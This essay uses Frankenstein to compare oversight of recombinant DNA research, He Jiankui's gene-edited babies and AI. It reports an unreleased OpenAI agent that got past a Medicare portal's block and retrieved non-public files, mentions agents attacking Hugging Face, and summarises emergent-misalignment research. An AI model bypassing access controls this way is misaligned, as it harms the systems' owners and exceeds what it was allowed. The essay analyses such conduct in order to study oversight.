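Vellucci first proposed a complete ban, which failed. He then voted for the ordinance but filed an affidavit recording his opposition to it, Dalton reported the next day in *City Council Approves DNA Research*. Barbara Ackerman, the councillor who had steered the recommendations through, said the city could not stop the research anyway, because scientists who could not do it in their laboratories would do it "in their basements in Belmont", a neighbouring town. A review board would have had the same difficulty stopping Victor. Cambridge made staying tolerable by letting researchers who accepted its conditions carry on at Harvard or MIT,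 with colleagues and equipment they would not have had in a basement.

The ordinance contains no provision about monsters. At the hearing, Vellucci had said that "anything could come out" of the laboratory, which was too vague for an inspector to check. The board replaced this with narrower questions that a laboratory could answer, such as whether a particular bacterium was living in a technician's gut.

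The rules also outlasted the panic. In December 1977, *DNA Panel Hears Advice, Ponders Goals* (Dahl, 1977) described three former members of the review board advising the new committee on how to monitor the research. The Cambridge Public Health Department's *Cambridge Biosafety Committee Policies Procedures 2009* (2009) still required a permit before anyone began such work. When biologists in the city took up CRISPR, a much more precise method of editing genes, the same committee reviewed their experiments. Its staff director told Cambridge Day that the committee had so far seen no inherent additional risk.

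George Church, a Harvard geneticist who took part in the early research, told The Harvard Crimson that the fear had been both exaggerated and too small. He said that almost all of it concerned accidental release, and that people ignored the possibility of deliberate misuse. Sullivan's letter supports his account, since it lists accidents among the board's subjects but not deliberate misuse. The board worked carefully for a hundred hours, but nobody had asked it to consider that question.

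### He Jiankui's confidants

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies, twin girls. He had used CRISPR on them as embryos, in a project for couples in which the father had HIV, and the girls could pass the changes on to their own children. Scientists widely condemned the experiment. Franklin, in *Mary Shelley’s Frankenstein*, cites it as a reason to go back to the novel and says that He worked without recognised academic or bioethical oversight. That is true, but unlike Victor Frankenstein, He did not work alone.

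He Jiankui told many people what he was doing before the public knew. Cohen (2019), in *The Untold Story of the ‘Circle of Trust’*, reported that about five dozen people outside the study knew or suspected. According to RNZ (2019), they included leading scientists in China and the United States, business executives, a fertility specialist and at least one Chinese politician. The list should be read with some caution because a public relations specialist hired by He compiled it, and a man accused of acting alone benefits if others knew. It also groups people who knew with people who only suspected. But emails and interviews confirm that some scientists knew.

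One of them was Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate at the University of Massachusetts. *American Nobel Laureate Knew About Chinese Scientist Gene-Editing Babies* (Choi and Marchione, 2019) used emails obtained through a public records request to show that He Jiankui told Mello about the pregnancy long before the announcement. Mello objected but stayed on as an adviser to He's biotech company. By then an objection could not have prevented the pregnancy, but it could have alerted someone to any further ones.

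How closely others were involved is in dispute. In *The US Scientists Who Knew About CRISPRed Babies*, Williams cites a report by the health news site STAT that Michael Deem, He's former adviser at Rice University, regularly received data about the research subjects during the trial. Deem denies this through his lawyers. Stanford University investigated three faculty members who had dealt with He and cleared them of wrongdoing in April 2019. William Hurlbut, a Stanford bioethicist, said in an Associated Press report carried by the Arizona Daily Star, "Many people knew, many people encouraged him."

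In *Why were scientists silent over gene-edited babies?*, Kofler (2019) says that several scientists who kept quiet about their doubts described feeling uneasy, and defended their silence partly by saying that they had not been sure what He Jiankui intended to do. This defense has some merit, because a scientist who hears a colleague talk about a reckless plan cannot easily tell whether he will carry it out, and a false accusation could end a career. Choi and Marchione found scientists still debating, after the births, whether and how to raise the alarm about troubling research. So the people He confided in had at most a vague duty to raise concerns and no obvious place to raise them, and he could ignore any advice they gave him.

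Ethics review should have given someone the chance to refuse the experiment, but according to The Scientist, He Jiankui forged the reviews, and a Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison. A forged approval is worse than none because it leads colleagues and patients to believe that a committee has already asked the difficult questions. The forgery also shows that requiring approval works only if someone checks with the committee.

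The law was unclear as well. RNZ describes the Chinese rules as arguably prohibiting the experiment, though some of their wording was soft. *Could anyone have stopped gene-edited babies experiment?* (2018), an Associated Press article in The Philadelphia Inquirer, observes that nothing stopped He despite a scientific consensus against heritable editing. Consensus had been enough at Asilomar, where the researchers who wanted to do the experiments had helped form it. He had not committed himself to anything, and he found ways to do the work without the approval of those who disagreed.

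The Chinese government ordered a halt to the team's work on 29 November 2018, three days after the news broke, so an authority with the power to stop He existed and could act quickly. Nobody appears to have warned the government privately before then, and it is uncertain whether a letter from one of the sixty would have been enough. The government acted under worldwide condemnation, and it might have ignored a private warning from a foreign academic a year earlier.

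### Twelve weeks to an email

On 18 June 2026 OpenAI was evaluating an unreleased AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on the internet without a person directing each step. The agent was asked to research public spending on medicine in Australia. When a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, blocked some of its requests for information, the agent bypassed the block and retrieved files that were not public. In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, an OpenAI spokesperson said that the company's models "took actions we did not intend" and that the company had found no evidence of access to patient records. Australian ministers called the impact minor.

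Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government noticed the Medicare breach at the time. After other OpenAI agents attacked the software platform Hugging Face in July, the company reviewed billions of earlier runs, and its security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. OpenAI emailed the government on 10 September, using an address meant for tips from the public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the next fortnight from documents that a minister tabled in parliament. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, first saw the email almost 36 hours after it was sent. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office learned of the breach on 19 September, and the public on 24 September.

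Twelve weeks passed between the breach and OpenAI's email to the agency. OpenAI did not know about the breach for nearly eight of those weeks, then knew for about four without telling the agency. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports the explanation that Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, gave a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. He said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and had since learned that it is better to inform people "even with partial information". This is a more respectable reason than Victor's fear that people would think him mad. But whatever the agent itself had done, the portal had a flaw that anyone else could have used until 15 September. If OpenAI had written on 12 August and the agency had moved at the same pace, the portal would have been taken offline about four weeks sooner.

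Kwon also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. OpenAI therefore deserves some credit for investigating and disclosing the breach, and the Australian government has to explain its own failure to detect it. On the day the breach was announced, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that investigators would examine why government systems had missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

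The agency was not eager for publicity either. On 18 September its chief information security officer wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree to publish nothing about the breach unless both sides consented. It is normal to keep a weakness quiet until someone has repaired it, but the portal had been offline for three days. The emails suggest another motive, since some officials worried that OpenAI would go public before the government was ready. Disclosure to the public can thus be delayed for different reasons than disclosure to the authorities.

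No Australian law had set a deadline. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, a Reuters report of 10 November, says that OpenAI and its rival Anthropic acknowledged to parliament that notifying was at their discretion, and that both would welcome a law. The United States had no such requirement either, according to Fortune (2026). The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the gravest within two. A 15-day limit counted from 12 August would have brought the news to Canberra two weeks earlier, provided the breach counted as serious. It would not have shortened the eight weeks before OpenAI noticed the breach.

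On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the incident. He promised legislation in 2027 and a regulator that could impose significant penalties. The recommendations are worded more softly than the announcement. *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), published by Bot Mutiny, a small site that follows such incidents, quotes the review. It recommended that the government "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting and explore legal protection for companies that disclose incidents and near misses. It also recommended that officials look at a new offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model. The government did not publish the review's findings. *Australien nimmt KI-Entwickler stärker in die Pflicht*, a report by the Swiss site cash.ch, adds that Albanese did not say when the new duties would begin.

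### Letting outsiders in earlier

A duty to report begins when a company learns that something has gone wrong. Other proposals would let outsiders see the work before then. "We Must Pace the Frontier", Dario Amodei's essay of 12 September, called for slower development and proposed embedding third-party evaluators in AI companies as a first step. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it, according to the news agency ANI. An evaluator working inside OpenAI might have learned of the Medicare breach in August, or in June if they had been watching that run. The terms of the evaluator's access would have determined what happened next. Evaluators who can neither halt a run nor warn an outside party without the company's consent know more than He's sixty confidants did, but are otherwise in much the same position.

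Illinois Senate Bill 315 uses independent audits. The main advantage of a legally required audit over a pledge is that it does not depend on a company's continued goodwill. Its weakness is that auditors mostly examine what has already happened. They could have asked OpenAI in the autumn why nobody had noticed the breach in June, but they probably would not have caught it in June themselves.

President Trump signed the White House accord of 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It combines internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary, and NDTV Profit reported that it is not legally enforceable. Cambridge told its universities to run roughly similar internal committees, but it also set up a city committee with the right to inspect them and gave the health commissioner the power to close a laboratory. The accord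 gives no official a comparable power.

### The cases against the five conditions

The table applies the five conditions for effective oversight drawn from Victor's story. The Medicare breach column describes the arrangements in force at the time of the breach, before the later proposals.

| Condition | Cambridge, 1976–77 | He Jiankui, 2017–18 | Medicare portal, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timely information | Met: the board studied the P3 work while a moratorium held it back | Partly met: dozens knew or suspected, but the news did not reach anyone who would act on it | Not met: the government heard after twelve weeks |
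| Competence | Mostly met: lay members questioned experts at length, but nobody asked them about deliberate misuse | Met among the scientists who knew | Partly met: OpenAI could recognise the breach once it looked; the agency had not detected it |
| Independence | Met: no member was a research scientist | Mixed: some who knew had ties to He or his company | Not met: OpenAI reviewed its own agents and chose when to tell |
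| Power to stop | Met: a moratorium, then fines and closure | Not met until the news was public | Partly met: the agency could shut its portal but had no control over the agent |
| Continued duties | Met: inspections, illness reports and permits | Not met: nobody who knew had a clear duty to follow up | Not met: OpenAI promised changes only afterwards |

Some of these judgments are debatable. Cambridge meets both conditions only if the review board and the council are counted together, since the board was independent but only the council had power, and many of its members were politicians concerned about voters. This may be a sensible way to divide the work, because the board could follow the evidence without having to win an election, and the council's moratorium forced Harvard and MIT to cooperate with it.

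He Jiankui's case shows most clearly that competence is separate from the other conditions. The people who knew about his experiment probably understood gene editing better than any ethics committee in Shenzhen, but their knowledge did not protect anyone. The case is also evidence against the belief that secrecy was Victor's main mistake.

The Medicare breach is harder to classify because OpenAI could have stopped its own agent at any time but didn't know it needed to. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reported that Kwon told the inquiry the company would monitor its models more closely during training and notify affected parties at once. Closer monitoring would address the eight weeks in which OpenAI didn't know about the breach, and faster notice would address the four weeks it knew but hadn't told those affected. Both commitments are voluntary,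 though the Australian bill would make at least the second a legal duty.

### What three cases cannot prove

Cambridge met the conditions best and had the best outcome, but the table doesn't prove that the conditions work, mainly because of how these cases became known. Cambridge is well known partly because its mayor talked about monsters. He Jiankui's experiment is known because it went ahead. If a colleague once talked another biologist out of a similar plan, there was no birth or scandal to report, so private advice may be more effective than the record suggests. The Medicare breach came to light only because OpenAI searched for it and wrote an email. Companies that never searched are missing from the comparison, and they may have done worse.

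There is also nothing to compare Cambridge with. The absence of a disaster could mean that the ordinance prevented one, that the NIH guidelines were enough without it, or that the experiments were never as dangerous as people feared. Choosing between these explanations would require accident records from similar laboratories in places that had no such ordinance. Without that comparison, it is also impossible to say whether the months of delay were worthwhile, because nobody knows what illness they prevented or what discoveries they postponed.

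The outcomes also have little in common as harms. They include a bacterium that might escape, two children with altered genes and a few files on a government server, and a rule that suits one may be useless for another. Site visits make sense for a laboratory, but an agent that can reach a distant server at night needs faster oversight than a committee can provide. Anyone who fills in such a table also already knows how each case ended, which makes it easy to find the condition that was missing.

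Better evidence would have to include the occasions when nothing went wrong. The Australian review's suggestion about near misses could be more useful here than the proposed offences, because a record of near misses would show how often a problem arises and who catches it. OpenAI's search through billions of runs could also provide the number in which its agents stayed within bounds, if the company published it. With such figures from several companies, some with embedded evaluators and some without, researchers could begin to examine whether the evaluators made any difference.

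## Two rival lessons: do not make it, or do not abandon it

Some readers take a lesson of restraint from *Frankenstein* and think Victor should never have made the creature, while others take a lesson of responsibility and think he should have looked after him. A reader can believe both about the first creature, but has to choose between them when he asks Victor for a mate to end his loneliness. Agreeing would be the kindest thing Victor could do for him, but it would mean making another being of the same dangerous kind.

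Victor describes this conflict to Walton on his deathbed. He says he had a duty to secure the creature's happiness as far as he could, but that his duties to other human beings came first because more happiness and misery depended on them. He concludes that he was right to refuse to make the creature a companion. The argument is serious, although Victor makes it just after saying that he has reviewed his past conduct and found nothing to blame.

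### Victor's risk assessment

When Victor reconsiders his promise to make a second creature, he has three years' experience of the first. He worries first that she might be far more malignant than her mate, since he knows nothing about her character. She would not be bound by the first creature's oath to leave Europe. The two might also loathe each other, which would leave the first alone again and angrier than before.

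He next worries about children, who could make the survival of mankind "precarious and full of terror". Finally, he asks what right he has to escape the creature's threats by imposing that danger on future generations, who never agreed to the bargain.

Victor's evidence about the female creature's character is weaker than he supposes. His only earlier case is the first creature, who blames his crimes on loneliness and ill-treatment. That case is some evidence of how creatures behave when their makers abandon them, but much weaker evidence of how one would behave if she woke to a companion.

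The argument from future generations is stronger. After Victor refuses to make the mate, the creature murders Clerval and Elizabeth, and Victor's father dies of grief. About a billion people were alive when Shelley wrote. Even if making the mate would have saved those three lives, it would have led to more deaths on average unless the chance of it causing human extinction was below roughly three in a billion, and nobody could have been confident that the chance was so low.

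But the same calculation would rule out almost anything that someone could imagine ending the human race, including much harmless chemistry, because a tiny probability multiplied by a billion deaths outweighs most benefits. The argument therefore needs some evidence that extinction could really happen this way. Victor's only evidence is his own reasoning that evening, and he asks nobody else to check it.

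Victor also treats refusal as the safe choice. It prevents a race of creatures from existing, but it leaves one creature alive who has a new grievance and knows who Victor's relatives are. A defender of Victor can answer that the creature alone is to blame for the murders, and that a man who gives in to threats will receive more of them. Both points are fair, but anyone deciding what to do still has to predict how the other party will respond, and Victor predicts this badly.

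### An ecological model of the creature's descendants

In an October 2016 paper in *BioScience*, the biologists Nathaniel Dominy and Justin Yeakel tested Victor's fear that the creature and his companion would have children. Victor tore up the companion's body on impulse, but in the abstract, which appears in Dartmouth's *Professor Dominy’s new paper* (2016), they judge the decision prudent because it "averted our own extinction by competitive exclusion". Competitive exclusion is the principle that when two species live on the same limited resources, the one with an advantage eventually eliminates the other. Ecologists formally defined it only in the 1930s.

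Dominy and Yeakel used the Lotka-Volterra competition model, which biologists also apply to invasive species. In its standard form it consists of two equations:

dH/dt = rH × (1 − (H + aC) / K)

dC/dt = sC × (1 − (C + bH) / L)

H is the number of humans and C the number of creatures. The rates r and s are how fast humans and creatures, respectively, multiply when they have plenty of room. K is the most humans the land could support without creatures, and L is the most creatures it could support without humans. The number a measures how much each creature takes from humans, and b measures how much each human takes from creatures. If one creature uses what two people would have used, a is 2.

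The human population stops growing when H + aC reaches K, and shrinks if the sum goes higher. Suppose the land could support equal numbers of either species. If a is greater than 1 and b is less than 1, the creatures can keep increasing even where humans have filled the land, and they eventually displace all the humans. The growth rates r and s affect how soon this happens, but not which species survives.

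The inputs came from the novel and from population figures for 1816. Dominy and Yeakel inferred a low death rate because the creature's gunshot wound heals in the novel. They also considered his height of eight feet and, according to Malone (2016) in *'Frankenstein' predicted concept key to modern biology*, his ability to eat a wider range of foods than people can. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Find That Frankenstein's Monster Could Have Wiped Out Humanity* gives the resulting growth rate as 1.5 times that of humans. Collins, in *Victor Frankenstein*, adds that Dominy and Yeakel assumed competition would harm humans more than it would harm the creatures.

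The result was human extinction in roughly 4,000 years, but accounts of the paper differ over which continent this figure applies to. Smithsonian magazine gives 4,188 years, with a faster extinction if the pair went to South America. Collins gives the year 6006, which is 4,188 years after the novel's publication in 1818, as the earliest date for extinction if the creatures stayed in Europe. But Dartmouth's *New Horrors in Frankenstein* (2016) quotes Dominy's figure of "as little as 4,000 years" alongside a worst case set in South America. The Christian Science Monitor's *A female Frankenstein would lead to humanity's extinction, say scientists* reports that Europe's larger population might have held the creatures off, although their low death rate made this doubtful.

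All of these accounts agree that South America was the more dangerous destination. The creature offers to live there on acorns and berries, far from people, and Victor at first finds this reassuring. But with few humans to compete against, the creatures would multiply sooner and then spread. Yeakel called this "an invasion-biology problem" in UC Merced's *The Real Horror of ‘Frankenstein’* (2016), and suggested that the offer may have been somewhat treacherous. Nothing in the novel suggests that the creature had worked this out. His promise could be sincere and still lead to the same result, because the model does not depend on the creatures disliking humans.

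Marc Cadotte, an ecologist at the University of Toronto, raised several objections in The Christian Science Monitor. He called it a large assumption that beings made from dead bodies could have children. The two species would probably also kill each other directly, which the equations leave out. Birth rates, death rates and the amount of food that land can yield also change over time.

Yeakel answered the last objection by moving the story to the present. He placed the pair in Manaus, a Brazilian city of about two million people, raised the number of humans the Amazon basin could support to 10 million, and got about 4,460 years. The answer may have changed so little partly because most of the time passes while the creatures' population is still small. Two creatures whose numbers doubled every century would take about 2,900 years to reach a billion, but little more than three centuries longer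 to reach ten billion.

The abstract's claim of "empirical justification" for Victor's reasoning is too strong. The equations come from real ecology, but the figures for the creatures are guesses about an invented animal. Once those guesses give the creatures a large enough competitive advantage, human extinction follows, and the model mainly estimates when. Four thousand years is also long enough for people to notice eight-foot creatures and respond. Dartmouth's announcement calls the study a thought experiment, and it is useful as one because it turns Victor's vague dread into a chain of assumptions that others can dispute one at a time, as Cadotte did.

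### Restraint without "playing God"

In the passage where Victor changes his mind, he worries about the second creature's character, the children she might have and the people who would suffer. He never says there that making life belongs to God alone. So the restraint lesson does not depend on the religious objection that Peake's play and Whale's film attached to the story.

The philosopher Henk van den Belt examined the charge of playing God in *Playing God in Frankenstein's Footsteps* (2009), a paper on synthetic biology, the design and construction of new organisms. He found that secular organisations used the charge most, and that liberal theologians generally denied it was a religious argument. In his view, synthetic biology offends a deified Nature more than the God of the Bible. If he is right, a campaigner who accuses a biologist of playing God is claiming religious authority for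 an argument that many theologians don't consider religious, and still has to explain what is wrong with the experiment.

Someone who makes this charge may mean something better, that a scientist's power exceeds the scientist's knowledge. The critic would then be clearer if they named the missing knowledge, as Victor does when he admits that he cannot tell what the second creature will be like. This would also tell the scientist what evidence would change the critic's mind.

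The political theorist Langdon Winner came to the novel through the common complaint that technology is out of control. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), whose last chapter is titled "Frankenstein's Problem", he argued that people can lose control of machines that have no will of their own. They come to depend on large technical systems and then adjust their aims to suit what the systems require. In Winner's reading, Victor puts a powerful invention into the world without considering what place it could have there, and then tries hard to forget it.

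This diagnosis belongs with the responsibility lesson, but Winner's remedy is a form of restraint. He suggested that people temporarily disconnect or take apart some of their systems to find out how much they depend on them and whether they want them back. Unlike Victor's destruction of the second creature, this restraint is reversible, and people learn from it. It works only while somebody can still disconnect the system without doing serious harm, and Victor lost that chance with the first creature the night he brought it to life.

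### Others would carry on

Restraint works for Victor because nobody else can do what he does. The creature tells him this when asking for a mate. Victor later keeps others from repeating his work by refusing to tell Walton how he made the creature, although his secrecy does much harm earlier in the story. Several AI companies, however, build similar systems by similar methods, so one company stopping would not keep the technology out of the world.

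People who work at these companies made the same point in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported that the first signatories worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and included chief executives and chief scientists. *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the list made that day by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), had 867 names and 267 anonymous entries, and 70 signatories had added a comment. The total later rose above 1,200.

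The letter is only a few sentences long. Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates* quotes the signatories as saying that society may need "the option to buy time" to deal with new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. They add that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, so they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

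Automated AI development uses AI systems to do the research that produces the next ones. It is the closest thing in AI to Victor's fear that his creatures would have children, since each generation would help to make its successor, possibly faster than people could check the results. The comparison is limited because these successors need data centres and electricity, which somebody has to pay for and governments can measure and restrict.

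The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* stresses that the open letter calls for neither a halt nor a pause. The blogger thezvi endorsed the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* as a request to prepare for future coordination. Fortune (2026) found the wording careful and slightly vague. The letter does not specify what danger would justify slowing down, who would decide or how long the slowdown would last, which is partly why more than a thousand people can agree on it.

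Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. With two companies, each does best if it carries on while its rival slows down, next best if both slow down, worse if both carry on, and worst if it slows down alone. Each is better off carrying on whatever its rival does, so both carry on and end up worse off than if they had slowed down together.

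The companies may not be in this dilemma, however. A developer who believes that a race could end in disaster even for the winner might prefer to slow down whenever its rivals did. Game theorists call this an assurance game, and it is easier to solve because each side mainly needs reliable information that the other has slowed. Inspections or records of computer use might provide that. In a true prisoner's dilemma, each company would still be tempted to cheat, so an agreement would also need penalties. The letter's request for both "technical and governance tools" covers either case. Axios reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the day after the letter was published that he had discussed the "need" to slow down, but a company could say this sincerely in either game.

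Governments had already shown that they could delay a company's product. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. Both measures limited access to finished models. Slowing research on future models is harder because that work happens inside the companies, and it is harder still across borders.

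The argument that others would carry on is a good reason not to expect much from one company's restraint, but it is a poor excuse for doing the dangerous thing oneself, and it does not prove that stopping achieves nothing. If a rival would release a similar system three months later, stopping gains three months, and their value depends on whether anyone uses them to improve the safeguards. The signatories could also have threatened to withhold their work. Walton's sailors made him turn the ship round because he could not sail it without them, and AI companies cannot train their models without researchers. The signatories instead asked the government to act and carried on working, so their letter is much closer to a petition than to the sailors' demand. Dario Amodei's proposals in September went further in the same direction.

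### The case for care

Bruno Latour, a French philosopher and anthropologist of science, drew the opposite lesson in his essay "Love Your Monsters". *The Monsters of Bruno Latour*, the introduction by its publisher, the Breakthrough Institute, summarizes his view that Victor's sin was the fright that made him abandon the creature, and that people should raise their technologies as they would raise children. Latour (2015) recalled that the essay began as part of a long review of a book about environmental politics. He had compared people's reactions to ecological trouble, on the left and the right, with Victor's flight from the creature.

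Latour criticized the wish to abandon a technology once it causes trouble. He pointed out that Victor loudly confesses to being too ambitious but says much less about running away, so his confession hides the worse offence. Latour also wanted to reinterpret the precautionary principle, the rule that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay protective measures. He took it as advice to follow every innovation closely and deal with its unexpected consequences, whereas many people take it as advice to do nothing until the risks are known.

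Scientific American applied the idea to Elon Musk, who had warned that AI developers were "summoning the devil" and was also planning for people to live on other planets. The article described this as Victor's urge to run away, on a larger scale, and argued that it would be better to educate the "child" so it could learn to behave.

Clive Hamilton, in *Love Your Scapegoats*, replied to Latour by rewriting the plot. In his version Victor is only an anxious assistant, and the real maker is Waldman, the chemistry professor. The assistant runs away and has a breakdown, while Waldman stays and glories in what he has made. This exposes a gap in Latour's argument, because Waldman abandons nothing. A maker can be devoted to an invention and still be very slow to admit that it is hurting somebody. Devotion to a technology is common, since many companies monitor their products closely, invest in them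 for decades and defend them in court. The public needs makers to pay attention to the harm and sometimes to be willing to give the invention up.

Eileen Hunt's reading avoids this difficulty because she treats the creature literally as a child. In *Mary Shelley and the Rights of the Child* (2017), published under the name Eileen Hunt Botting, she reads the novel as a series of thought experiments about what parents owe their children. Shelley removes the mother, the family and the law one after another, leaving a stateless orphan whom everyone mistreats. Hunt argues that Victor owes the creature food, shelter, education and love because the creature needs them, and would owe them even if neglect had made the creature sad and harmless. This claim is stronger than Latour's but applies to fewer technologies, since crops and power stations do not need love.

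In *Revisiting the lessons of Frankenstein*, Koplin and Massie (2020) apply the same idea to entities that may or may not have needs. They write about brain organoids, which are small pieces of human brain tissue grown in a laboratory, and chimaeras, which are animals that contain cells from another species. The abstract of their *Lessons from Frankenstein 200 years on* calls the novel, in a sense, a work of bioethics written a century and a half before the discipline existed.

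*Science, politics, ethics and the pandemic* quotes Koplin and Massie's view that Victor's "most serious moral error" was failing to consider his obligations to the creature. They do not condemn his decision to pursue the discovery, which might have saved lives. They conclude that scientists who create an entity for an experiment should give weight to its interests and distrust any prejudice they feel against beings that look or behave differently.

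The novel supports the second lesson when the creature first speaks to the family whose cottage he has been watching. The father, old De Lacey, is blind and listens to him kindly. When the others come home, the creature seizes the old man's hand and begs him for protection. De Lacey's son Felix tears him away and beats him with a stick. Felix may have thought his father was under attack, so prejudice may not explain all of his violence. But the creature recalls that the others were all horrified when they saw him, and that one of the women fainted.

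The word "most" in Koplin and Massie's first claim is open to challenge. Victor also lets a court execute Justine while he keeps quiet about the real murderer, and many readers will think that worse than his neglect of the creature. Their case is stronger as a claim about causes. If Victor had looked after the creature, it would probably not have committed the murder for which Justine was hanged.

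### Duties to the public and duties to the machine

Writers who say that developers must not abandon AI often treat two duties as one. The first is a duty to the people whom a system might harm after its release. Drug companies have a similar duty to watch for side effects that trials missed, change the instructions, withdraw a drug if necessary and pay compensation. For an AI developer, this means monitoring its systems, correcting faults, withdrawing systems it cannot fix and accepting liability for damage. OpenAI did this kind of work when it searched its old runs for breaches like the one at Medicare. This duty does not depend on believing that the system has feelings.

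The second is a duty to the AI system itself, and it exists only if the system has interests. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza made the best-known case for it in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (2015). They argue that if one being deserves moral consideration and another does not, there must be some relevant difference between them. They add that there could be artificial beings that do not differ from humans in any relevant way, and conclude that such beings would deserve the same consideration as humans. The argument does not show that any existing system is such a being.

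Schwitzgebel and Garza reject the reply that makers may treat a machine as they like because it owes its existence to them. They imagine a couple who have a child, give him some happy years, and then painlessly kill him because they would rather spend the money on something else. The child owes his existence to the couple, but that does not excuse the killing. Schwitzgebel and Garza conclude that makers would probably owe more to such a machine than to a human stranger, much as parents owe more to their own child. The creature demands that Victor honor this duty when they meet on the glacier.

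Schwitzgebel and Garza also recommend two design rules. Developers should make systems that users react to in a way that fits the systems' real moral status, and they should avoid making systems whose moral status is unclear. Shelley's creature breaks the first rule because his face makes people deny him the consideration he deserves. A chatbot with a warm manner and no feelings would also break it, because users would give it more consideration than it deserves. The second rule is advice not to build something, out of concern for the thing itself. A maker who cannot tell what a being would need, or could not provide it, has a reason not to make it. Victor asks whether the second creature would be wicked but never considers what her life would be like.

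The two duties can conflict. If a system is dangerous, the duty to the public may require the developer to shut it down or retrain it, and either step might wrong the system if it has interests. Some conflicts are easy to resolve. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, so it can withdraw a model from use without destroying it. But when someone has to choose between the duties, the evidence is very unequal, because people can already document the harm an AI system does to them, while there is no accepted test for whether the system can be harmed.

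### Does kindness make a creature safe?

The care lesson includes the prediction that a creature whose maker looks after him will not become a killer. The novel gives this a good deal of support. The creature steals food from the De Laceys until he realises how poor they are, then stops and secretly gathers firewood for them. After they reject him, he saves a girl from drowning, and the man with her shoots him. He kills William only after that. Nearly all of this evidence comes from the creature's own account, but the account is consistent and he admits his crimes in it.

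Frankenstein's creature wants company and feels pity and gratitude before anyone has treated him well, so kindness would have built on feelings he already had. Developers cannot assume that an AI system starts with a good nature. A language model starts as a very large set of numbers with no useful behaviour. Training adjusts the numbers, first so that the model predicts text well and then so that it produces answers its developers reward. The model's tendencies come from this training, and they may differ from what the developers wanted, because a model can learn to earn the reward in a way nobody intended. Researchers call it misalignment when a system pursues aims other than those its developers intended. Being polite to the model after training does not normally change the numbers.

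Defenders of the care lesson can reply that training is a kind of upbringing. Alan Turing similarly proposed, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), building a machine like a child's mind and then educating it, partly through rewards and punishments. On this view, developers are doing what Victor should have done when they choose a model's training examples and correct its behaviour, but they repeat his mistake if they do it carelessly.

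*Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues, gives the reply some support. The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied computer code with security flaws and did not warn the user. The model then gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code, such as that AI should enslave humans. It did so about a fifth of the time on a set of selected questions. The effect did not appear when the user in the training examples requested the same flawed code for a computer security class. The model had apparently learned something broader than how to write bad code, and what it learned depended on the setting in which the code appeared.

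But the experiment also shows that training a model is very different from treating it kindly. Nobody mistreated the first model or was gentle with the second. The results differed because the examples did, and the researchers discovered how far the change had spread only by testing for it. Turing foresaw part of this problem when he remarked that the teacher of a learning machine would often know very little about what was going on inside it. Parents cannot see inside a child either, but they know that the child is human, with the needs and feelings children usually have, and they can draw on long experience of how children turn out. A developer with a new kind of model has much less to rely on and needs to test it before release, however conscientious the training has been.

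Even in the novel, a good upbringing does not guarantee good conduct. Victor says that his parents were indulgent and that no one could have had a happier youth, yet he grows up to abandon the creature and let Justine die. Del Toro's film removes this counterexample by giving him an abusive father.

Dominy and Yeakel's model suggests a further limit to the lesson against abandonment. Their equations include growth rates, competition and the capacity of the land, but not upbringing. Even gentle, well-educated, vegetarian creatures could crowd humans out by eating the food humans need. Victor could have reduced that danger only by limiting their number, and the time to do that was before he brought the second creature to life.

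## How the comparison affects the public, scientists and AI models

The lessons people take from *Frankenstein* matter in practice only if the comparison changes how somebody thinks or acts. Craig Venter assumed that it does when he complained that fear is easy to sell. But a comparison can have three effects, and one does not guarantee the others. It can lead more people to notice a technology and argue about it, make them more afraid of it, and improve or worsen their understanding of what could go wrong and how. For instance, Alfred Vellucci's talk of monsters probably drew attention to the DNA research in Cambridge without helping anyone work out what a laboratory should test for.

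### The frame and its first test on AI

Researchers who study news coverage treat the comparison as a frame, a way of presenting an issue that emphasizes some of its features and suggests a judgment. *A Typology of Frames Specific to Science-Related Issues*, by the communication scholars Nisbet and Scheufele, lists it as "Pandora's box / Frankenstein's monster / runaway science". The paper describes the frame as combining a call for precaution in the face of possible catastrophe with fatalism, the belief that the path is already chosen and action is futile. The two conflict, because precaution might lead someone to campaign for a regulator, which a fatalist would consider pointless.

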